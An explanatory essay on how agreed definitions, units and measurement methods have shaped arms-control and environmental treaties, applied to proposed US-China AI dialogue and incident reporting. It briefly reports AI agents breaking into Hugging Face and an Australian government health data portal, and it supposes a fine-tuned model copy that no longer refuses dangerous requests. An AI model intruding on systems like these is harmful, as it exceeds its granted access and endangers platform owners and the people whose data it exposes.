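# Shared definitions and measurement standards as a step toward international agreements on AI

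## What standards, measurement and treaties are, and how they might be linked

Rival states may find it easier to agree on limits to something if they first agree on how to define and measure it. Several arms control and environmental treaties came after years of joint technical work, and some diplomats now want similar work on artificial intelligence (AI). On 23 November 2026, at a United Nations summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres argued for comparable assessments and common terminology, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). He also asked governments to begin discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks that would include common approaches to testing, as allAfrica (2026) reported. The summit sought common principles and methods that each state could adapt to its own system, rather than a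 treaty, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

A technical standard is a documented, agreed way of defining, measuring or testing something, such as the octane test for petrol. It binds nobody until a law or treaty makes it binding. A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Arms control includes more than treaties. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, define it as agreements by which states control the research, development, production, fielding or use of weapons, and they count informal and even unspoken understandings among the successes. They find that legal form has made little difference to whether such restraint lasts, and that fear of the other side answering a breach in kind has made much more.

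### Three versions of the claim

The weak version of the claim is only that standards came before treaties. We can check this from dates, but dates can't establish whether the standards contributed to the treaties, since many things come before a treaty.

The middle version is that standards made treaties easier, meaning that shared terms and instruments helped negotiators agree sooner, agree on tighter limits, or keep more delegations from walking out. Evidence for this would include a dispute that a common measurement resolved, and ideally a similar negotiation that lacked one and went worse. Few negotiations are similar enough to compare, so most of the argument has to rest on tracing individual cases closely.

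The strong version of the claim is that the treaties would not have been made without the standards. Nobody can observe this directly, because it concerns a history that never happened. One workable treaty whose parties had not agreed on any measurements beforehand would disprove the claim as a general rule. Counterexamples from other treaties would not disprove it if it is only about one particular treaty.

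Shared standards could precede a treaty without helping to cause it, because political interest could produce both. Two governments that already want a limit will fund joint studies, send good scientists to them, and sign a treaty at the end. At first glance, the nuclear test ban talks, which opened in 1958 with a conference of scientists on how to detect explosions, fit this explanation about as well as they fit the claim that standards help bring about treaties.

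Lamberth and Scharre divide the prospects of arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness. Feasibility depends on clear rules, on the parties' ability to comply and to check on each other, and on how few countries have to agree. Shared measurement helps with clear rules and with checking, but it does little directly for desirability. Lamberth and Scharre's main example suggests how much desirability matters. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet states have broadly renounced chemical weapons and kept nuclear ones, because nuclear weapons are worth so much more to their owners. Better instruments would not have reversed that, but measurement can still affect what governments want indirectly, by showing them a harm that they had not known about or had thought small.

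People who think states' interests decide whether treaties get made have a version of this argument for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread. They expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what "AI stability" is. That condition is partly a matter of shared concepts, so the two camps disagree less than they seem to.

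### Five things a limit needs

A hypothetical treaty between two rivals has a single article, which bars each party from holding more than 500 long-range drones. To apply it, the parties need five things.

1. A definition. Suppose they settle on "an uncrewed aircraft that can fly more than 1,000 kilometres". They must still decide about cruise missiles, which fit those words, and about airframes that sit in storage without an engine.
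2. A unit. The obvious one is the single aircraft. But if each of one side's drones carries a tonne of explosive and each of the other's carries 50 kilograms, then 500 aircraft means 500 tonnes for the first side and 25 for the second. The second side will want to count by payload.
3. A threshold, meaning the measured value above which the ban applies. Here it is 500. The definition has another one tucked inside it, at 1,000 kilometres.
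4. A test method. The same drone may fly 1,100 kilometres empty and 900 with a full load. Until the parties fix the load, the fuel and the altitude for the test, nobody can say whether the treaty covers it.
5. A baseline, the agreed starting figure. Say the first party declares 640 drones and the second 520. The first must scrap 140 and the second 20. Inspectors could in principle enforce a flat cap without any baseline, by counting to 500, but with no declared list to compare against, they could not tell whether thirty drones in a barn were a breach or part of the permitted stock. Had the treaty required a cut of one quarter instead, the parties would keep 480 and 390, and each would gain by overstating its starting figure.

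Nearly every one of these choices shifts some burden from one party to the other. This complicates the idea that experts can settle neutral technical questions first and leave the politics to diplomats. Whoever sets the load for the range test, for example, may have decided whether a whole fleet counts. Because these choices matter politically, early technical agreement can settle real disputes, but a government that dislikes the likely limit also has reason to resist that agreement.

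A careless definition can make a limit ineffective. Before the First World War, states banned poison gas only when it came from projectiles. In its first large gas attack, at Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which Lamberth and Scharre note was technically allowed.

A complete ban depends less on measurement, because its threshold is zero and the choice of unit hardly matters. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A ban also does not need to rest on a physical quantity. The 1995 protocol against blinding lasers covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness and sets no figure for their power, and Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far. The claim about measurement therefore applies mostly to agreements under which the parties keep some of a thing and give up the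 rest, as in the Cold War treaties on nuclear missiles. The rules of those treaties were complicated, but Lamberth and Scharre point to two advantages that offset the complexity: only two parties had to agree, and the limits applied to building weapons in peacetime, not to using them in war.

Late in 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a limit that had almost none of the five elements. According to the US Treasury secretary, both accept that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding was not in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have yet to decide which actions count as major or how much human participation would be enough.

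### Checking on the other side, and starting without limits

Monitoring is the collection of data on what the parties do. Verification is the judgement, from those data and other evidence, of whether a party keeps the agreement. The two jobs can be separate, as they are at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear programmes do not feed weapons programmes. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the agency's inspectors report what they find to a board of 35 member states. If the board concludes that a state is breaking its obligations, it can take the matter to the UN Security Council. Any punishment, such as sanctions, is up to the Council, because the agency has no power to impose it.

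Monitoring takes several forms, and START I, a treaty that cut US and Soviet long-range nuclear arms, combined most of them. Each side carried out routine and short-notice inspections. At certain sites, it also stationed inspectors around the clock to examine every vehicle and container large enough to hold a weapon limited by the treaty. Each side also watched the other with national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and other instruments a state uses to observe another state without its help. Both promised not to interfere with them. Some earlier agreements, such as the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on defences against them, relied on each party's own intelligence for verification. Relying on such instruments limits which units a treaty can use, because a state can count missile silos from satellite images but not the warheads inside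 a missile.

An agreement can clearly prohibit something without providing a way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States rejected one proposed verification method for the convention because it was concerned about proprietary information.

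Countries can also stop cooperating on a treaty even when its agreed measurements still work. New START, the successor to START I, had definitions, numerical limits, inspections and data exchanges. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, and President Vladimir Putin gave Western support for Ukraine as the main reason. Russia and the United States both said they would keep to the numerical limits. The definitions and units were as good as before, but without inspections neither country could easily confirm that the other was keeping to the limits.

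States that are not ready for limits can take smaller steps. A confidence-building measure lets rivals see or predict each other's conduct, usually without limiting arms. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that US and Chinese officers met in Shanghai in November 2026 to discuss how to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters between their forces. The planned US-Chinese line for AI incidents is another such measure. US officials announced it around a September summit that ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). Some governments may want to go no further. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports, while his administration keeps talking to Beijing about the technology's risks.

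A more formal way to begin is a framework convention, a first treaty that sets up research, reporting and regular meetings. It leaves limits to later treaties, called protocols, which states join separately. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to cooperate on research and observation of the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 then limited the chemicals that destroy ozone. This follows the same order as the claim, with measurement before limits. But a state can stop after the first step, so signing a framework convention is weak evidence that it will accept the limits. The United States joined the climate convention of 1992 but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets for industrial countries.

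### The vocabulary of advanced AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training, in which computers adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it does well on a large body of examples. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. Hatz defines frontier AI slightly differently, as highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. The difference would matter in a treaty because a model that newer ones have overtaken no longer meets the first definition but may well still meet the second.

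Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For ordinary language models, a rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text would take about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do.

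An evaluation is a structured test of an AI model's abilities or tendencies. The result depends on elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and settings that testers use to bring out the model's best performance. A model given one attempt and no tools may miss a software flaw that it might find if testers let it run code and try fifty times. An agreement that relied on evaluations would therefore have to specify the elicitation as well as the questions.

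Governments have not settled what such tests should look for. Goldberg writes in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that they disagree sharply over what makes AI dangerous, and that developed and developing countries are especially divided. Critics also doubt that much can be learned from older treaties, because AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect and is developed largely by private companies. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when it fails, because finding out that a nuclear method would not work for AI is itself a lesson. This is a fair reason to study older treaties, but it does not justify copying their methods.

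As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the development of advanced AI. The closest heads of government have come to a common measurement programme is the non-binding *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* of 9 November (Government of the Netherlands, 2026). Its signatories promise common technical standards and comparable evaluations, and see a role for the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in this work. Nine governments signed that day, but the United States and China did not. By 23 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France counted 18 leaders, according to allAfrica. The UN took up autonomous weapons in 2013, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that states meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to spend two more years on a possible accord, without committing themselves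 to binding limits.

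## Defining what an agreement covers

A definition determines which things a treaty's rules and thresholds apply to. Under the drone treaty imagined earlier, a state with 501 long-range drones would break the cap of 500, but a state with 5,000 aircraft that can each fly 990 kilometres would comply, because none of them meets the treaty's definition of a drone. Engineers can therefore gain more by designing around a definition than by staying just under a threshold, since the treaty doesn't limit anything outside the definition.

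### Warships weighed without their fuel

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total weight of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each country could keep: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Navies had been weighing their ships in different states of loading, so the treaty defined a single measure, "standard displacement". This was the weight of a ship ready for sea, with her crew, guns, ammunition, food and drinking water aboard, but "without fuel or reserve feed water" (spare water for her boilers). The treaty also defined the ton as 2,240 pounds.

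The treaty left out fuel because a navy with distant bases needs more of it, and counting it would have forced that navy to give up armour or guns for range. But this meant that the treaty treated two battleships of 35,000 standard tons as equal even if one carried 2,000 tons of oil and the other 5,000, so that they put to sea at 37,000 and 40,000 tons. Oil could also help protect a ship without counting towards its treaty tonnage. American designers already lined the sides of battleships with tanks, some of them full of oil, to absorb the blast of a torpedo.

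Designers exploited the other definitions even more. The treaty defined a capital ship as a warship of more than 10,000 tons, or one with a gun of more than 8 inches, and set no limit on how many smaller ships a navy could build. All five navies soon built cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. The American *Pensacola* was some 900 tons under the limit because her designers had been so anxious to save weight. Japan's *Myōkō* class was well over the limit, which breached the treaty outright, but nobody had the right under the treaty to go aboard and check.

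The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it exceeded 10,000 tons. Japan laid down the *Ryūjō* in 1929 at a planned 8,000 tons so that she would fall outside its carrier allowance. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 ended this exemption by counting carriers of any weight, before the *Ryūjō* had entered service. The US Navy exploited a clause in the Washington treaty that let the parties add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to existing ships. It applied the clause to two carriers it was converting from unfinished battlecruisers, and listed them at 33,000 tons, the most the treaty allowed, although they weighed about 36,000.

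The standard ton was still useful despite these problems. It gave five rivals one figure to argue about, and their race to build battleships did stop for more than a decade. The delegations worked out the definition at the conference itself, which lasted about twelve weeks, after the American government had already proposed large cuts. That timing counts against the view that measurement has to come first.

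### A heavy missile that nobody had defined

Fifty years later, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an important limit without agreeing on what it covered. Their Interim Agreement of May 1972, half of SALT I, froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles and barred both sides from converting launchers for "light" missiles to hold "heavy" ones. American negotiators worried about heavy missiles, which could carry more and larger warheads and might one day destroy American missiles in their silos.

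The two delegations never agreed on the line between light and heavy missiles. The United States expressed regret about this in a unilateral statement and said it would treat any missile "significantly greater" in volume than the largest existing light one as heavy. The Soviet side did not accept this definition. The two sides did agree that silos would not become significantly larger, which they took to mean an increase of no more than 10 to 15 per cent in their dimensions. Even that limit could allow a much larger silo, because growth of 15 per cent in both diameter and depth multiplies the volume by 1.15³, or about 1.52.

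The Soviet Union then deployed the missile that NATO called the SS-19. It replaced the SS-11, which had been the largest light missile in 1972, but was much larger and carried several times the payload. It was heavy under the American statement, and critics in Washington accused the Soviet Union of cheating. When American officials raised the matter in 1975, Soviet officials correctly answered that their country had never accepted the American definition. The US government didn't charge a violation.

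SALT II, signed in 1979, finally defined a heavy missile as one whose launch weight or throw-weight (the weight it can send towards a target) exceeded that of the heaviest light missile then deployed, the Soviet SS-19. Because the Soviet Union had built the SS-19 before the two sides agreed on a definition, the new missile set the upper limit for light missiles instead of counting as heavy.

The American negotiators had tried and failed to define the term before signing, which weakens any reading of this as a case for settling terms first. In May 1972 the choice was between a freeze that left the term undefined and possibly no freeze. The definition was missing because one side had a reason to keep it out. The Soviet delegation very likely understood the term well enough and knew what its designers were working on, in which case more joint technical work would not have produced an agreed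 figure.

### Why the chemical weapons ban has two definitions

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, has a more elaborate solution. It treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Specialists call this the general purpose criterion. It covers chlorine, which factories use by the million tonnes and which is on none of the convention's lists, as well as chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

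Inspectors would struggle to apply that rule alone, because they can't see intentions and nearly every chemical plant handles something toxic. So the convention also has three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1 holds agents with little peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a state may keep no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 3 holds chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, and a plant generally has to be declared once it produces more than 30 tonnes of one in a year. With these lists and figures, a company's lawyer can tell whether the firm must report, and inspectors can send samples to laboratories that have performed well in regular comparison exercises.

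The lists do not define a chemical weapon. If they were the whole definition, a new chemical would be legal until the parties listed it. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, when no schedule included that family of chemicals, but its use was still illegal under the purpose rule. The parties added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, which made them subject to routine declaration and inspection.

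A weakness of the purpose rule is that a government can lie about what a stock is for. The reference to quantities helps, since no medical use requires fifty tonnes of a nerve agent. Quantity proves much less when a chemical has large civilian markets.

### One definition of AI in three legal settings

The most widely adopted definition of AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. The OECD adopted it in 2019 as part of a non-binding recommendation and revised it in November 2023. In 2024, the European Union used most of the wording in its AI Act, which is binding law. The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, used the definition that year in a treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence.

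| Text | Objectives | What the system does | Autonomy and change after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "human-defined objectives" | makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | designed for varying levels of autonomy |
| OECD, 2023 | "explicit or implicit objectives" | infers from its input how to generate outputs, now including content | systems vary in autonomy and adaptiveness |
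| EU AI Act, 2024 | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023 | designed for varying levels of autonomy; "may exhibit adaptiveness" |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | as OECD 2023 | as OECD 2023, for outputs that "may" rather than "can" influence environments | as OECD 2023 |

The 2023 revision accounts for chatbots and image generators, which produce content, a type of output the first version did not mention. It also accounts for trained models, which may pursue an aim that no human wrote down. The word "infers" separates AI from ordinary software. The preamble to the EU law uses the same idea to exclude programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

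This case supports the view that shared definitions make it easier to agree on laws. Within about a year, a non-binding text supplied the core of a regulation and a treaty, so their drafters had one less thing to negotiate. But the definition is wide enough to include spam filters as well as frontier models, so it establishes only which systems the rules cover, and other articles have to specify which of those are dangerous.

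Those articles differ greatly. The EU law bans some practices outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places duties on high-risk systems. The Council of Europe's convention requires its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities, or private bodies acting for them, use AI. For other private companies, each party may choose how to address the risks. Matters of national defence fall outside the convention, so it would not cover a military laboratory training the most capable model in the world, even though that model would meet the definition of an AI system. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it mostly excludes research on systems not yet in use. The convention does not limit how capable a model may be or how much computing power a developer may use to train it. Parties have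 to assess whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but the convention imposes neither.

China is not a member of the OECD or of the Council of Europe, so the two leading AI powers have had to look elsewhere for common terms.

### One dialogue with two names

Chinese and American officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and at the end of the visit the governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a continuing dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another round in November. Xinhua, China's state news agency, called the subject artificial intelligence in *Urgent* (2026). The White House called it "super intelligence", or SI, and said that both sides had agreed to the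 term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

China's foreign ministry did not quite confirm that, replying that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, soon referred to the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. The difference in wording hardly matters for a dialogue, because everyone knows what the meeting is about, but it would matter in a treaty. Trump uses the new term for AI in general, while researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people in nearly every field. Under the researchers' definition, a limit on superintelligence might not cover any system that exists today.

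The governments also want different things from the talks. Guo called the talks a pathway to global governance of AI, with the United Nations at the centre. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

Stan notes that the White House fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident for the channel, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

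Analysts who spoke to VOA suggested triggers that would cover different incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, expected one trigger to be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health data portal. Triolo's trigger would cover the first incident but not the second, because Australia is neither country. Chan's would probably cover neither, because neither is known to have caused damage on the scale of a hospital shutdown. Triolo also said each government would first need a domestic rule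 requiring companies to report serious incidents, or it would have little information to pass on.

The AI channel may not need a definition. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 did without one. The two governments set it up for use "in time of emergency", left each leader to decide what an emergency was, and used it in the Middle East war of 1967. The AI channel could help in the same way. Christopher LaRoche, whom The Straits Times quotes, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A telephone call would be a first step toward giving that assurance.

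In 1971, the same two superpowers took on a duty to call, promising to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. They had to describe the event because a government can only break a duty to notify if both sides know when the duty arises. The US-Chinese channel so far resembles the earlier arrangement, which had no such duty, and adding one would require an agreed definition.

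### Levels of risk in place of a red line

Before the November round, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, put a shared classification and grading of AI risks first on its list. It argued that coordination cannot begin until the two sides agree on what a "major risk" is and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It then listed rules for the channel, covering which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what should follow if a government fails to report. People involved on the Chinese side told the account that time had been too short in September and that specifics would have to wait until November.

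Liu Chong, a Chinese security scholar, has proposed that the two countries agree on common terms for AI risks and on graded levels of response, instead of a single red line. A single red line makes the whole agreement depend on one definition, and the story of the heavy missile suggests that each government will fight to place the line where it doesn't restrict its own plans. With several levels, a dispute about one boundary matters less, since an event that one side puts at level two and the other at level three still leads to a telephone call.

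The International Nuclear Event Scale has been used since 1990 to rate nuclear events on levels from one to seven. Chernobyl is rated seven. Japan first rated the 2011 Fukushima accident well below that and raised it to seven a month later. A scale therefore doesn't stop a government from starting with a low rating, but this one let everyone see how much the rating had changed. But a government can agree to every level on a scale and still accept no limit on anything. Someone who wants certain AI systems never to exist would also need a red line, and would have to say exactly where it lies.

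### What came of the November round

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

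Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when negotiations would start. Chinese accounts of the understanding on military AI also differ from the one Bessent gave after the meeting. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent spoke of humans taking part in any military decision, while Xinhua reported Xi saying that the countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". Xi and President Joe Biden had reached a narrower and clearer understanding in November 2024. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

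The leaders' meeting was separate from the round of talks that the two governments had promised. The Taiwanese outlet UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that they had scheduled that round for 27 November, again within the trade consultations. It is unconfirmed whether the talks took place on that date, or whether they produced a definition of an incident or anything else. Three days before the scheduled date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. This would partly avoid the quarrel over incidents, since a duty before release applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. But the two governments would then have to agree on what counts as a system and when a changed system counts as a new one.

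### Three hard cases

Suppose a treaty required independent tests of every new frontier model before release. A company tests its model and publishes the parameters. A second company then fine-tunes a copy, meaning that it trains the copy a little further on its own examples, and the copy no longer refuses dangerous requests. The OECD definition of an AI system does not settle whether the copy needs its own test, because the model meets that definition both before and after the change. The treaty also needs a rule on when an altered model counts as new. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. That threshold exempts thousands of small firms, but also the second company, which may have used less than a thousandth. A rule based on the effect of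 the change would cover the second company, but someone would have to test the copy to find out whether the rule applied.

Distillation is the training of one model (the student), usually smaller, on the outputs of another (the teacher). In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released several small models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with its large model R1. If a treaty defines its subject by training compute, a student may fall outside it because the compute that went into the teacher isn't counted. The Washington treaty similarly left fuel out of a ship's official weight, although fuel added to what the ship could do. The choice between the two definitions of a frontier model also matters, because a student slightly weaker than its teacher may not be among the most capable models of its time but can still have the dangerous ability that worried the negotiators.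 If the student's developer is in a different country from the teacher's and obtained the outputs without permission, the parties must also decide which of them has to declare the model.

The 700 agents at Hugging Face could be counted in different ways. Under a treaty on models, they might count as one model, or very few, however many copies were running. Under a treaty on incidents, they could count as one event or 700. If an alert required $1 million of damage and each agent caused $10,000, no single agent would trigger it, although together they would cause $7 million. Insurers have faced the same problem. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers went to court over whether the two aircraft had caused one "occurrence" or two, with billions of dollars at stake. Juries found one occurrence for the insurers whose policy form defined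 the word, and two for a group of insurers whose policies did not.

Pairing a broad rule with detailed lists, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, would handle these cases better than any single definition of a model. The broad rule could cover any system with a named dangerous ability, whoever trained it and whatever its source, and a list could specify which models companies should routinely declare. The convention's test of purpose transfers badly to AI. A tonne of sarin has hardly any innocent use, but a model that finds flaws in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who exploit them, and its developer can truthfully declare a peaceful purpose. A purpose rule would therefore suit the use of models better than their development.

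## Units for counting unlike things together

The parties to a treaty can simply count objects if it limits only one kind, but a treaty that covers several kinds, like the large and small drones of the imagined treaty, needs to specify how much of one is worth how much of another. A unit of equivalence lets the parties add different kinds together. They give each kind a weight, multiply its amount by that weight, and sum the results.

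A limit on a weighted total works better than separate limits or a limit on the raw total. Separate limits force negotiators to bargain over every item, while a limit on the raw total lets a state replace ten tonnes of a mild chemical with ten tonnes of a potent one.

Scientists can measure how strongly each thing produces a given effect compared with a reference, but governments have to choose which effect to count and over what period, which things should share a limit, and how long to keep using a figure after research has improved on it.

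### Tonnes weighted by their effect on ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone depletion potential (ODP) of a substance is the total ozone loss that a given mass of it causes, divided by the loss that the same mass of CFC-11 causes, so CFC-11 scores 1.0. The atmospheric scientist Donald Wuebbles proposed the measure in the early 1980s, and the Montreal Protocol later adopted it.

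The treaty's first list, as printed in *The Montreal Protocol* (2019), gives 1.0 to CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 to CFC-113 and 0.6 to CFC-115. Halons, the bromine gases in some fire extinguishers, score between 3.0 and 10.0. Under the counting rule in UNEP's *Article 3* (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme), each party multiplies its annual production of every listed substance by that substance's ODP, then adds up the results within each group:

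calculated level = Σ (tonnes × ODP)

It does the same for imports and exports, and its consumption is production plus imports minus exports.

If a country replaces 100 tonnes of CFC-12 with 100 tonnes of CFC-115, its calculated level falls from 100 ODP tonnes (100 × 1.0) to 60 (100 × 0.6), although it still uses 100 tonnes of gas.

The unit also lets each state choose its own cuts. The 1987 protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFCs from the 1986 level by the end of the 1990s. Suppose a country used 600 tonnes of CFC-11 for foam, 300 tonnes of CFC-12 for refrigeration and 100 tonnes of CFC-113 to clean circuit boards in 1986. Its baseline is 600 + 300 + 80 = 980 ODP tonnes, so it must get down to 490. It can cut CFC-11 to 110 tonnes and leave the other two uses alone, or give up CFC-12 and CFC-113 entirely and keep 490 tonnes of CFC-11. By the treaty's weights, both options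 do the same damage to the ozone layer. The negotiators therefore didn't have to decide which industries each country should cut back, and governments could look for the cheapest cuts after signing, when they knew more about substitutes. The *Montreal Protocol* also allowed one party to transfer some of its calculated production to another, to save money or cover a shortage.

The drafters limited this freedom by putting CFCs and halons in separate groups. In a single group, a country could have given up one tonne of halon-1301, which has an ozone-depletion weight of 10.0, and been allowed ten more tonnes of CFC-11. Those amounts do about the same damage to the ozone layer, but firefighters had few substitutes for halons, and in 1987 the parties agreed only to freeze halons while halving CFCs.

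The choice of which effect to measure also matters. The same list gives each CFC's effect on the climate, and CFCs rank differently by this measure than by their effect on ozone. A factory that replaces CFC-11 with an equal mass of CFC-113 reduces its effect on ozone by 20 per cent but raises its effect on the climate by 29 per cent, so whether the change is an improvement depends on the treaty's purpose.

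The list describes its ODPs as estimates, and the *Montreal Protocol* lets the parties adjust them after reviewing scientific assessments. They have seldom done so. In 1995, the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the ODP of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. The scientific assessment of 2010 put CFC-12 at 0.82 and halon-1301 at 15.9, but the treaty still uses 1.0 and 10.0. New weights would have changed every party's baseline and reopened negotiations. The errors also mattered less as the phase-out went on, because a substance's weight makes no difference once its tonnage reaches zero.

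### Warming, and the choice of a century

Global warming potential (GWP) does the same job for greenhouse gases, with carbon dioxide as the reference. It needs one more choice. The treaty's ODPs count the damage over a substance's whole life in the atmosphere, but part of any carbon dioxide emission stays in the air for many thousands of years, so somebody has to say when to stop counting. For a horizon of H years,

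GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ F(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ R(t) dt

where F(t) is the extra heat that the remains of one kilogram of the gas trap at time t, and R(t) is the same for one kilogram of carbon dioxide. Methane traps a great deal of heat but mostly disappears within a few decades. A longer horizon therefore adds little to the top of the fraction and a lot to the bottom.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has published these values for methane:

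| IPCC report | Over 20 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 63 | 21 |
| 1995 | 56 | 21 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 |
| 2013 | 84 | 28 |
| 2021 | 80 to 83 | 27 to 30 |

The values change from one report to the next because of new research. The gap between the two columns, a factor of about three, comes from the choice of time horizon, and no measurement could settle which horizon is right. That choice can reverse a country's priorities. Using the 2013 values, a country that emits 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and one million tonnes of methane would count its methane as equivalent to 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century and 84 million over twenty years, so methane is its bigger problem only on the shorter horizon.

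Governments chose a 100-year period for global warming potential (GWP) and then fixed the values for accounting. Under the Kyoto Protocol, countries counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide until 2012, although the IPCC had by then published values of 23 and 25. In 2018, the parties to the Paris Agreement settled on 28 for their reports. If countries had followed the latest science instead, the reported figure for one million tonnes of methane would have risen from 21 to 28 million tonnes with no change in emissions. The parties to the Montreal Protocol also fixed the values when they added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which harm the climate but not ozone, in 2016. UNEP's text requires parties to use the GWPs in the treaty's annexes. New Zealand copied the method into domestic law. New Zealand Legislation's *Ozone Layer Protection Amendment Regulations 2018* (2018) defines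 a carbon dioxide equivalent tonne as a tonne of the substance multiplied by the 100-year GWP listed in a schedule.

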